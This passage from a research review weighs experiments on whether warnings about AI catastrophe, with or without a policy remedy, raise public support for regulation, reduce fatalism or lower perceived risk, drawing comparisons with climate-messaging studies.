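This problem affects some of Roniger's findings less than others. The differences in risk perception were significant on several measures, although those measures overlap, and an article devoted entirely to risks would be expected to raise risk perception most. All three articles raised support for an agency. Claims about which emotion or belief explained which effect deserve much less confidence, because many analyses were possible and the comparison was not randomized.

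The most useful result for advocates may be that the fear article raised support for regulation above the control group's level. It also raised risk perception. At least one threat-only message about AI catastrophe therefore worked without a remedy, which would be surprising if such warnings generally drove people into denial.

### Other randomised experiments on AI warnings

Other researchers have since randomly assigned warnings about AI, but they made different comparisons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts read either one of three warnings or a baseline article about a technical way of making AI safer. After reading, the experts were slightly less inclined to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and slightly more inclined to think that researchers should worry about them, though these shifts were too small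 to distinguish from chance. The survey compared a danger with a possible solution, but the solution was technical, and no group read the same warning with a policy added. AI experts are also probably harder to persuade than the general public.

Most of the experiments with the public vary the danger they describe. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some about catastrophe and others about present threats. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on AI campaigning, the headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. That weakens the objection that extinction warnings distract the public from present problems, but it doesn't show how people would have responded if the headlines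 had mentioned a law.

The same essay describes a March 2026 trial in which Social Change Lab, a British research group, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. The group's earlier funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, lists job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk among the harms to compare, but doesn't mention adding a policy to any of the messages. The 1,063-person message comparison that Trippenbach and colleagues cite also varied the theme of the warning.

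One finding from the British trial bears on Roniger's mediation analysis. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, whereas Roniger's explanation turns on fear and hope. A remedy might affect anger in either direction. Readers could become angrier on learning that a workable law exists and that lawmakers have not passed it, or calmer on learning that someone has a plan. An experiment that measured only fear and hope would miss both reactions. (The link between anger and action is a correlation as well, so it has the same weakness as the link between perceived efficacy and support.)

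*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment that mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions. It included a "Doomsday" group, which read articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check that a single reading session could shift views at all. Participants answered questions before and after reading. This group could serve as the threat-only condition in a test of policy remedies, but the experiment had no matching group that read about the same risks along with a remedy.

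### Awareness has grown since 2023

When Roniger's participants answered, few Americans thought of AI as a possible cause of extinction. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI, and anyone who names AI, robots or computers is counted as aware. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share counted as aware rose from 7% in the first survey to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026.

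The Existential Risk Observatory calls its method rough and does not rely much on the exact figure of 34%. It recruits about 300 people through Prolific, an online panel, and some do not take every question seriously. Sampling error alone is about five percentage points in either direction. The jump from 24% to 34% is still larger than sampling error would usually produce, and the figure has risen in every survey.

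People can name AI as a threat without worrying about it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. The two surveys asked different questions of different populations, so both could be right. Together they give little support to the idea that the public has simply become more frightened since Roniger's experiment.

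Greater awareness could still change the results if the experiment were repeated. In the experiment on science funding, the writing exercise raised support by 0.21 standard deviations, compared with unrelated writing, among people who knew little about the subject. It had almost no effect on support among people who knew more. A warning about AI may likewise have less effect on readers who have heard it before. If so, the fear article would have a smaller effect today than in 2023, while readers would still learn something new from a remedy they had not come across.

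## Whether a remedy raises support for regulation, and whether people then act

Measuring what a remedy adds to a warning requires first knowing the effect of the warning alone. Several studies have measured that effect, but most had no control group, and some of the supposedly threat-only material also named a remedy.

### What warnings achieve by themselves

The Existential Risk Observatory ran the earliest of these studies. It showed 500 American and Dutch adults one of ten articles or videos about AI and human extinction, with 50 people per item, and asked the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*). Most of the titles mentioned only the danger, such as CNN's "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race". One Dutch newspaper piece also called for a more ambitious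 digital policy.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new articles and videos and added questions about policy. An open letter from technology leaders had just called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. On average, the share of participants who said that AI companies should pause rose from 24% before the article or video to 39% afterwards. The share who wanted the US government to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly rose from 22% to 35%. Many others answered "maybe" both times.

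These are large changes for a few minutes of reading or viewing. News events could hardly explain them, because so little time passed between the two sets of answers. But the study had no control group, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The sample was also not typical of Americans. In a comment on the study, Peter Wildeford pointed out that unadjusted samples from Prolific, the online panel it used, are unusually liberal and educated.

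At least three of the seven items paired a warning with a policy remedy. CNN interviewed the computer scientist Stuart Russell on "why A.I. experiments must be paused", CNBC presented Gary Marcus's case for a six-month pause, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for shutting down AI development. Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rose by 1.5 points after the CNN and Yudkowsky items and by 1.2 after the CNBC item, more than after any of the other four.

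The items that proposed a halt seem to have made people keener to vote on one, but greater worry does not seem to explain the difference. In its companion results, the Existential Risk Observatory reports that concern about AI rose by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale after an article in *The Economist*, as much as after the CNN interview and slightly more than after the CNBC and Yudkowsky items.

This is weak evidence that naming a remedy helps. Each item had only 50 viewers or readers, and the items differed in format, speaker and outlet. The two Fox News items had the smallest effects on concern and on voting, and about 58% of participants expressed some trust in Fox News, compared with more than 80% for CNN, CNBC, *Time* and *The Economist*. Someone who says they would vote in a referendum might vote against the pause. The first questionnaire also asked about a pause, so every participant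 had just read about a remedy before seeing a warning.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson tested shorter texts on 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and the rest recruited online. Each person read one of four texts and answered questions, which took about three minutes in total. One text described experts' fears, another explained how AI systems pursue goals too literally, a third used the analogy of a child who must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company, and the fourth told a story in which humans gradually lose control. About 80% of readers said the text had made them more supportive of federal regulation, and 32% said "much more".

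Wilson calls it a definitive finding that such texts can change people's concern, but participants answered no questions before reading. They judged afterwards whether the text had changed their minds, so people who had always favoured regulation could easily report that it had made them favour it more. The answer scale was also unbalanced, with three degrees of "more supportive" and only one of "less". The study had no control group, so it can't show how many people would have chosen "slightly more supportive" after spending three minutes on an unrelated text.

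Of the four texts, only the one on experts' fears, which Wilson reproduces in an appendix, mentioned a remedy. It described the open letter calling for a pause. Its readers reported the smallest average change in support for regulation, 1.56 on a scale from −1 (less supportive) to 3 (much more). Readers of the story about losing control, which ended with humans unable to switch AI off, reported the largest, 2.04. With 25 readers per text, the differences among the four could easily be due to chance. There is no sign in these results that a bleak ending makes people less supportive of regulation.

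The Harvard survey took place at an event where Nate Soares gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then discussed it with a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the two speakers wrote, about 180 people attended and 89 answered both questionnaires. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

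The question told attendees to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded", so greater confidence in regulation gave them no reason to lower their answers. On policy, the survey asked only whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Agreement started at 93%, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96%. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

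Attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and some may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker. The talk summarised the case that advanced AI threatens extinction, but the book also proposes remedies, so the event was not clearly a threat-only message.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), from the University of Zurich, is the only one of these studies with a control group. Its three experiments in 2024 randomly assigned 10,800 people to see either no headlines or five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

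The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests. Reading a few headlines is less exposure than reading a whole article or watching a CNN interview, but these modest effects are still a reason to be careful with the larger changes reported in studies without control groups.

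Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether people would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, whether they supported policies on AI. Their article reports none of these results because it is about whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. It describes the existential headlines only by their theme, so readers cannot tell whether any of them also mentioned a call for regulation. The data are public, so other researchers could work out how catastrophe headlines affect support for regulation without running a new experiment.

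For now, the best randomised evidence that a warning alone raises support for regulation is still Roniger's fear article.

### A forecast joined to a promise

The largest experiment to combine a warning with a remedy is about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of three short statements by an invented politician, or none.

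Each statement began with a forecast about automation and AI and went on to a promise:

- In the pessimistic statement, jobs would disappear, wages would fall and "tech tycoons" would take most of the gains. The politician promised policies to protect workers.
- In the optimistic statement, productivity would rise and new jobs would appear. The politician promised policies to promote automation and AI.
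- In the balanced statement, the effects were uncertain and could go either way. The politician promised to do both, promoting the technology and protecting workers from it.

All three statements ended with the same hopeful sentence about a future in which everyone can thrive, so even the pessimistic one was far milder than a warning about extinction. It also named no particular policy.

Participants then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, and chose any policies they liked from a list of nine. Next, the researchers offered them three real Change.org petitions that matched the three statements, and people could agree to sign one or decline. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed those figures.

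| Change from the control group, in percentage points | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants policymakers to intervene | −2.6* | +4.0* | +6.7* |
| Willing to sign any of the petitions | −3.0* | −3.5* | +0.8 |
| Willing to sign the petition to promote AI | −1.3 | −3.4* | −0.9 |
| Willing to sign the balanced petition | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Willing to sign the petition to protect workers | −2.3* | −1.4 | +0.9 |

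(An asterisk marks a difference that is significant at the 5% level.)

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention the most but did not detectably change people's willingness to sign. The balanced statement also raised demand but made people less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue changes what people want from government but reduces their engagement.

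The lower rows of the table make that conclusion less worrying for advocates of regulation, because the balanced statement mainly reduced willingness to sign a petition they would not have supported. Overall willingness to sign a petition fell by 3.5 points, and willingness to sign the one promoting AI fell by 3.4. Willingness to sign the two petitions for protecting workers barely changed in total, rising by 1.3 points for one and falling by 1.4 for the other. These are net figures, so some people may have switched between petitions while others dropped out.

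Results also varied by country. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States. The 2.7-point rise in Germany could be due to chance. The balanced statement raised demand by 8.5 points in Italy, but its effects of 2.8 points in the United States and 0.3 in Germany could be due to chance. The balanced statement also raised willingness to sign by 5.1 points in the United States, but had no significant effect on it in Italy or Germany.

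People who read a statement had to answer questions about it before continuing, while the control group had no such questions. About a third of the people who began the survey did not finish it, and many of them left at this point. Those who left were more often young, less educated and on lower incomes. Battiston and colleagues reweighted the groups to match and found slightly stronger effects. They also repeated the analysis without people who had made three or more mistakes. The pessimistic statement then raised demand by 8.9 points and the balanced one cut willingness to sign by 6.5. This check could remove careless people only from the groups that read a statement, so the larger figures may partly reflect who remained.

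### Why the effect of the promise is unknown

Battiston and colleagues' experiment covers only two of the four cells in the two-by-two design, because participants read either one of three messages containing both a forecast and a promise, or neither. The 6.7-point rise after the pessimistic statement is therefore the combined effect of the gloomy forecast, the promise to protect workers and the fact that a politician was speaking.

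Very different stories fit that number. The forecast alone might have raised demand by 3 points and the promise by another 3.7. Or the forecast might have raised it by 9 points, and the promise then lowered it by 2.3 because some readers felt that the matter was in hand. In the first case a campaigner should include the promise, and in the second leave it out. (The components are invented; only their total comes from the experiment.)

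The balanced statement raised demand less than the pessimistic one. This could be because its forecast is milder or because it adds a promise to promote AI. Comparing the statements cannot separate these explanations, because the forecast and the promise change together.

Responses to the list of nine policies give weak evidence that the politician's promises affected support. Support for tax credits for innovation rose by 3.3 points after the optimistic statement and 3.6 after the balanced one, the two in which the politician promised to promote technology. It did not rise significantly after the pessimistic one. But the same two statements also forecast benefits from AI, which alone could have made tax credits more appealing. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose a little after all three statements, even the optimistic one, in which the politician promised to promote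 AI. Reading any political statement may have led people to tick more boxes.

The promise also differs from the remedy in most campaign messages. A campaigner might write that Congress should require safety tests, which implies that the law has yet to pass. The politician in Battiston's experiment said "We will implement policies", which sounds as though someone has already taken responsibility for acting. Every participant, including those in the control group, also saw the petitions' titles, which all called for policies, before deciding whether to sign. The petition results therefore measure the effect of adding a politician's promise when people are about to read a call for action anyway.

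Roniger's experiment remains the closer test because one group read about risks alone. Neither experiment shows whether adding a policy remedy to a warning raises support for regulation.

### From supporting a policy to acting on it

Across all groups, almost 43% of Battiston's participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3% (320 people) did, roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. The balanced petition received 52% of these signatures, the petition to protect workers 36% and the one to promote AI 12%.

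Much of this gap probably comes from the way the survey worked. Partway through, people agreed to sign, but they received the link only on the last screen, after more questions about their households, income, trust in institutions and use of technology. Battiston and colleagues had wanted to put the link next to the question, but the polling company did not allow it. Signing also meant leaving an anonymous survey for a public website. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country so that early signers would not stand out, but some people may still have been reluctant to give their names. Nobody asked the participants why they had not signed, so we don't know how much each reason mattered.

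The gap between promises and signatures also cannot show whether a remedy makes people more or less likely to act, because the researchers could not trace the Change.org signatures back to the statements people had read. The gap matters mainly for interpreting other studies. Roniger's participants said they intended to talk about AI, and the Existential Risk Observatory's said they expected to vote on a pause, but if only one in fifteen people who promise to sign a petition do so, those answers are weak evidence of what participants would do.

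The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention but not measured willingness to sign a petition, possibly because it raised willingness by too little for the experiment to detect. People whom a statement moves from "no" to "yes" on a simple question are likely to be the least committed supporters. If a quarter of the extra 6.7% were willing to sign either the petition to protect workers or the balanced one, willingness to sign those two would rise by a combined 1.7 points or so. The table shows increases of 0.8 and 0.9 points, which match that total, although each is well within the range of chance.

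That does not explain why the balanced and optimistic statements lowered willingness to sign. Battiston and colleagues found that the drop came from people with no clear prior view of AI's effect on jobs, and the researchers stress how uncertain those effects are. Someone who has just read that AI's impact "is uncertain" could sensibly decide to wait before signing. This explanation fits the balanced statement better than the optimistic one, which expressed no doubt.

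Distaste for politics is another possible explanation, and the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, suggests it. But the pessimistic statement also came from a politician, and it did not reduce willingness to sign.

A promised policy may make people think they don't need to act themselves. If a politician is going to protect workers, there is little reason to sign a petition asking for it. Of the possible explanations, this one matters most for choosing between a message that pairs the threat with a remedy and one that presents the threat alone, but it is conjecture, and Battiston and colleagues did not test it. Two of their three statements with a promise lowered willingness to sign, which fits the explanation, but the third made an equally firm promise to protect workers and did not. Its gloomy forecast might have made people more willing to sign and cancelled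 out the effect of the promise, but only a group that read the forecast alone could show that.

If the conjecture is right, people should be less likely to act after reading "The government will require safety tests" than after reading "Congress will require safety tests only if voters demand it", even though both name the same policy. A simple experiment could compare the two sentences.

A remedy that calms people does not necessarily stop them from acting. When Battiston and colleagues later showed some participants the petitions again, the balanced one made people happiest and provoked the least anger and fear, and it was also the one that most people had signed. This fits poorly with the British trial in which anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. However, the two studies asked about different actions, and a moderate petition may attract signatures simply because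 fewer people object to it.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that warning about nearer harms is enough to get people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues say that communication centred on existential risk "has not produced sustained mobilization", and they recommend focusing on concrete harms instead. Job losses are among the most concrete of AI's harms, yet a warning about them, combined with a promise of protection, did not detectably raise willingness to sign. This doesn't refute the recommendation, because a politician's abstract forecast about wages is very different from the story of a particular family.

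### How long the effects last

Most of these studies measured opinion within minutes of the message. The Harvard attendees answered again at the end of the same event. Otto reports that the Existential Risk Observatory did not test how long the effects it found lasted, and cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025, about two months after the experiment. The groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in their support for any of the specific policies.

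With about 750 people in each of the follow-up's four groups, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about five percentage points. The follow-up would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's 6.7-point effect if all of it had lasted. If only half had lasted, as in the research that Otto cites, the follow-up could easily have missed the remaining 3 points or so. However, the later results contain no sign of even a partial effect, since differences as large as those between the groups would arise by chance about 80% of the time.

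Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government both came between the two surveys, and either might have weakened the effect of a short political statement. Another explanation, suggested by Battiston and colleagues, is that messages that only bring an issue to mind fade faster than messages that teach people something. The politician's statement in their study contained almost no facts. A warning that explained how an AI system could escape human control, or how a safety test works, might last longer, but none of these studies surveyed readers of such a warning again later.

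At the follow-up, people reported more interest in AI, and about half said they had become more active on the subject or soon would, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. Battiston and colleagues do not attribute this to any of the statements, and answering a long survey about AI could have prompted it. Respondents were also describing their own intentions again. Two months earlier, about 43% had offered to sign a petition, but only 3% had done so.

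A bill can take far longer than two months to become law. With effects like these, a campaign that relied on a single message would lose much or all of its extra support before legislators voted, so it would need to repeat the message or ask people to act immediately. No one has yet tested whether a remedy helps with either. It might give readers something definite to remember, or it might matter only when they are asked to act, because people want to know what a petition calls for before they sign it.

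## Whether a remedy reduces fatalism or makes the threat seem smaller

Adding a policy remedy to a warning can change what people believe about AI even if it wins no extra support for regulation. Advocates hope a remedy will persuade fatalists that disaster is avoidable, but worry that it will also make disaster seem less likely. Both effects can occur in the same reader, because someone who comes to believe that safety tests would work has reason to be less fatalistic and to lower their estimate of the risk.

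Roniger's hopeful article raised risk perception less than the article that covered only risks. Its readers may have become complacent, or they may have concluded that a remedy makes catastrophe less likely. A patient who learns that antibiotics can treat a deadly infection would likewise think death less likely, while still considering the infection just as dangerous if untreated.

### Asking about risk with and without the policy

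Three questions can tell these reactions apart: how likely a catastrophe is if governments do nothing, how likely it is if they adopt the policy, and how likely they are to adopt it. If the answers are N, P and q, a consistent reader's estimate of the overall risk is

overall risk = (1 − q) × N + q × P

In the invented example below, two readers begin with the same beliefs and then read the same paired message.

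| Invented answers | Both readers before | Reader A after | Reader B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if governments do nothing (N) | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Risk if they adopt the policy (P) | 28% | 12% | 23% |
| Chance that they adopt it (q) | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Overall risk | 29.8% | 24.6% | 24.6% |

If asked only about overall risk, both readers would give estimates 5.2 points lower than before. But the message worked on reader A, who thinks unregulated AI is as dangerous as before and now expects the policy to cut the risk by 18 points instead of 2. It backfired on reader B, who now thinks AI itself is less dangerous and still expects almost nothing from the policy.

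The same answers can reveal two forms of fatalism. A person who gives nearly equal figures for N and P, whatever the policy, believes that nothing would work, while a person who puts q close to zero for every policy believes that nobody will act. Both expect the same future, but evidence that tests detect dangerous models might help the first person, while the second needs a reason to think Congress could pass the law.

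Even reader A's answers could rest on a mistake. A reader who mistook the proposal for an existing law would put q near 100%. The overall estimate would then drop sharply while N stayed the same, which would look like a sound inference. Researchers could catch this mistake by also asking readers whether such a law exists.

Researchers would also need to ask about fatalism and overall risk before asking about the risk under a testing law, because that question tells people in the threat-only group that such a law is possible. The Harvard survey asked about the risk with AI companies largely unimpeded, not under any policy.

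### Fatalism about AI

We can learn more from surveys about whether people want AI regulated than about whether they think regulation can still work. An April 2025 Pew Research Center report comes closer than most to answering the second question. It found that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. But those adults may still expect courts, companies or other governments to keep AI under control.

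The Seismic Foundation's finding that concern about losing control of AI fell is also hard to interpret. People may worry less because they think AI is controllable, or because they see no point in worrying.

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey that asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and to explain why in their own words. Of the 31.2% who disagreed, 8.8% wrote that AI would stay under human control. Many of them thought programmed machines were inherently under human control. Fewer expected people to regulate AI, including one who saw no threat "as long as AI is being regulated".

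Those few respondents had already made reader A's inference. They would probably rate the overall risk as low, but might give a much higher rating to the risk if governments did nothing. A survey that measured only overall risk would group them with people who think AI is harmless.

Another respondent complained about "doom and gloom", wanted more attention to AI's advantages, and added, "It is inevitable whatever AI becomes." People can evidently be fatalistic about AI without fearing it. This respondent thinks no one can influence the outcome but doesn't expect it to be bad, so a remedy aimed at frightened readers would not address their fatalism.

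Neither comment shows how common such views are. Respondents wrote whatever came to mind, and many more might have agreed with a statement about inevitability if they had been shown one. Rethink Priorities also did not formally analyse the comments of people who agreed with the extinction statement, who seem more likely to feel despair.

Roniger came closest to measuring fatalism in an experiment on AI, by asking how effective participants thought regulation would be. A high rating rules out complete fatalism, but a low rating does not prove fatalism, because people who doubt regulation may still trust technical research. Neither Roniger nor Battiston and colleagues report whether participants thought the outcome was already settled. Whether adding a policy to a warning reduces fatalism about AI therefore remains untested, and the closest experiments are about climate change.

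### A hopeful ending or a dire one

*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011), the best-known of these studies, proposed that dire warnings about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by doubting global warming.

In the first of two experiments, 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, reported how sceptical they were about global warming and how far they agreed with statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice." They then read a news article that began with facts from the UN's climate panel. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technologies that could reduce carbon emissions.

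According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, students who read the hopeful ending were more open to believing in global warming and more confident that science could solve it. Students who read the dire ending became more sceptical, especially those who believed most strongly in a just world.

If the same happened with AI, naming a remedy would reduce fatalism and make the threat seem more real, as Witte's model predicts. But there are several reasons to doubt that the result would fully apply to AI.

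Feinberg and Willer had some students read a message that ended with solutions and others read one that ended with extra warnings, so either the solutions or the missing warnings could explain the difference between the groups. The experiment did not test adding solutions to an intact warning, as an advocate would do by adding a sentence about safety tests to an AI warning.

The solutions were also mainly technological, so a student could believe engineers would invent cleaner energy without having any faith in Congress. The closer equivalent for AI would be an article about progress in technical safety research.

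The groups were also small, with about 48 students in each. At that size, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations more than half the time, although the earlier measure of scepticism may have made the test more sensitive. When small experiments do find a difference, the measured difference is often larger than the true one.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 45 people through Craigslist in 30 US cities. Half unscrambled sentences designed to strengthen their belief in a just world, such as "prevails justice always". Everyone then watched a video in which global warming put children in danger. Those who had unscrambled the just-world sentences became more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. This result supports the proposed mechanism, but it cannot show that a remedy helps, because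 none of the participants saw one.

The threat's unfamiliarity could make denial easier or harder. It should be easier because readers can dismiss a warning about AI catastrophe as speculation, whereas rejecting a warning about global warming means dismissing decades of measurements. But newcomers to AI risk also have less to defend than many of Feinberg and Willer's participants, who probably had settled views about the climate. Roniger's fear article does not seem to have led most of its readers to deny the threat.

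### A government plan added to a warning

A later experiment is much closer to the choice AI advocates face, because its remedy was a government policy. For *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism* (2015), Feldman and Hart randomly assigned 425 American adults in June 2014 to read one of four news articles. The threat-only article described the expected effects of climate change in the United States. The other three first described a real proposal from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut carbon pollution from power plants by 30% by 2030, then included the same paragraph about climate effects.

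Each of those three articles also made a different claim about the plan:

- that ordinary people were finding it easy to send the EPA their comments
- that the EPA would take those comments into account
- that the plan would be effective against climate change.

All three made people more hopeful. On a seven-point scale, hope averaged 3.23 after the threat-only article, 3.81 after the article on how easy it was to comment, 3.99 after the one on the EPA's willingness to listen and 4.24 after the one on the plan's effectiveness. People can feel cheerful about a future they think they cannot change, so more hope doesn't necessarily mean less fatalism. But the full-point rise after the effectiveness article is good evidence that a concrete policy changes how a warning feels.

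Fear did not change significantly overall, because political groups reacted differently. Moderates felt less fear after reading that the plan would work than after reading about the threat alone. Liberals showed no significant difference. Conservatives were the least fearful group after the threat-only article, and they seemed more fearful when the article included a plan that would work, but the increase was not statistically significant.

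The conservatives' reaction is the only hint in this experiment that a remedy makes people take a threat more seriously. Witte's model would explain it as a drop in denial, because conservatives who saw a solution no longer needed to dismiss the danger. But only about 33 conservatives read each article. And Feldman and Hart asked how fearful people had felt while reading the story, so some conservatives may have been reporting fear of the EPA rather than of the threat.

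Feldman and Hart did not ask how likely or serious climate change was, so their results concern fear, not risk perception. They asked how likely people were to take five kinds of action over the next year, such as contacting officials or joining a protest. None of the articles about the plan directly raised these intentions. A mediation analysis suggests one possible reason. The table gives its estimates of the indirect effects of the article saying the plan would work, compared with the threat-only article, in points on a seven-point scale of intended activism.

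| Political group | Effect through hope | Effect through fear |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | +0.39* | −0.11 |
| Moderates | +0.29* | −0.22* |
| Conservatives | +0.33* | +0.21* |

(An asterisk marks an effect that is significant at the 5% level.)

People who felt more hope or more fear also had stronger intentions to act. Among moderates, the plan raised hope but lowered fear, which offset most of the gain from hope and left a net gain of 0.07 points. A remedy can therefore make people more hopeful and less afraid while barely changing what they intend to do. These figures have the same weakness as Roniger's mediation analysis, because people who are naturally hopeful or fearful about the climate may be more politically active for other reasons.

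The experiment also can't isolate the effect of naming a policy. The articles with the plan ran to about 370 words and the threat-only article to 120. Their headlines also differed sharply in tone. One read "Severe impacts of climate change on the horizon," while another announced that an EPA plan could help. Every article about the plan also made an encouraging claim about it, so an advocate who writes only that Congress should require safety tests might produce a smaller rise in hope.

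### Claims of success often fail to persuade

Telling people that a policy will work does not necessarily convince them. The same two researchers, Hart and Feldman, tested this directly in a larger experiment, reported in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs on Intended Political Participation* (2016). They randomly assigned 1,426 American adults to seven groups of about 200. One group read nothing, and the other six each read a short article that described the harm from climate change and proposed either a carbon tax or investment in renewable energy.

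Each article encouraged or discouraged one of three beliefs: that people like the reader can take political action, that the government responds to the public, or that policies can stop the harm. The table shows how strongly people held each belief, on a seven-point scale, after reading either an article about it or no article.

| Belief | No article | Encouraging article | Discouraging article |
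|---|---|---|---|
| I am able to take part in climate politics | 4.51 | 4.87* | 4.37 |
| The government listens to people like me | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.02* |
| Laws to cut fossil fuel use would work | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.54 |

(An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that read nothing.)

The bottom row is the most relevant to a message that names a remedy. Telling people that government policies could prevent some of the harm barely changed their belief that laws would work. Even the 0.29-point gap between the encouraging and discouraging articles was not quite statistically significant in a simple comparison.

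People were more pessimistic about the government's willingness to listen than about the effectiveness of laws. Reassurance did not reduce that pessimism, but an article saying that the government was not responding to calls for action made people feel they had less influence. An advocate who explains how well AI safety tests work may therefore be answering a doubt that readers don't have. If they expect Congress to do nothing, as the Pew figures suggest many might, the explanation would not reduce that form of fatalism.

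It may also be easier to create fatalism than to cure it. Troy (2025) notes in *Can you picture it* that climate news often describes the harm alongside the difficulty of doing anything about it. An article that warns of AI catastrophe and adds that Congress is deadlocked would do the same. Such an article offers no hopeful remedy, and it could increase fatalism more than one that describes only the threat.

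The only reassurance that worked was an article saying that many Americans are able to take political action on climate change, which raised readers' confidence in their own ability to do so by about a third of a point. This fits the suggestion that a warning about AI should tell readers how to contact their representative as well as which law to ask for.

Hart and Feldman could not measure what a remedy adds to a warning, because their comparison group read nothing. Suppose the warning about floods and droughts had lowered people's faith in laws by 0.3 points, and the encouraging paragraph had restored it. The average would have matched that of the group that read nothing, even though the remedy had cancelled all the fatalism the warning caused. A group that read only the warning would have shown the 0.3-point drop.

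Hart and Feldman also suspect that one article could not shift opinions that years of partisan argument had hardened. AI policy is newer, and fewer people have a fixed view of whether safety tests would work. Roniger's hopeful article seemed to raise faith in regulation, even though it did not focus on a particular law. Beliefs about AI remedies may therefore be easier to change than beliefs about carbon taxes, at least until the parties take opposing sides. But psychologists have speculated that other failed attempts to raise people's sense of efficacy about the climate were never published, so the published experiments may make the task look easier than it is.

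### When good news lowers concern

The clearest evidence that encouraging information can make a threat seem smaller comes from an experiment on progress, not on proposed policy. In 2014, global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news like this would motivate people. Their 431 participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions.

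Compared with people who read the pessimistic message, those who read the optimistic one felt less distress, thought climate change was less of a risk to them, and were less motivated to help reduce emissions. The optimistic message also did not strengthen people's sense that they could make a difference, which Hornsey and Fielding had thought possible.

In this experiment, the optimistic message lowered perceived threat without the gain in perceived efficacy that would make including a remedy worthwhile. The lower estimate of risk may still have been sensible. If emissions have stopped growing, the danger is smaller than it would otherwise have been, and readers who believe the news should rate it lower. Some of the difference may also have come from the pessimistic message raising alarm rather than the optimistic one reducing it.

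A comparable message about AI would report that six AI companies have promised to hire external auditors, or that California has passed a transparency law. Advocates who mention such achievements to show that regulation is possible run the risk that Hornsey and Fielding identified. A proposed AI law is not progress of this kind, so it gives readers no reason to relax.

Researchers have also studied whether learning about another way to limit global warming makes people less interested in cutting emissions. In a 2017 experiment by Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues, 984 American adults either read about methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air or were in a comparison group. Reading about carbon removal in general, machines that capture the gas directly, or burning plant matter and storing the carbon made climate change seem less threatening, which was associated with less support for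 policies to cut emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about replanting forests did not have this effect.

These losses were indirect effects from a mediation analysis, and in some cases a direct effect in the opposite direction partly offset them. The experiment therefore provides evidence that a technical fix can make a threat seem smaller, but weaker evidence that it reduces overall support for other action.

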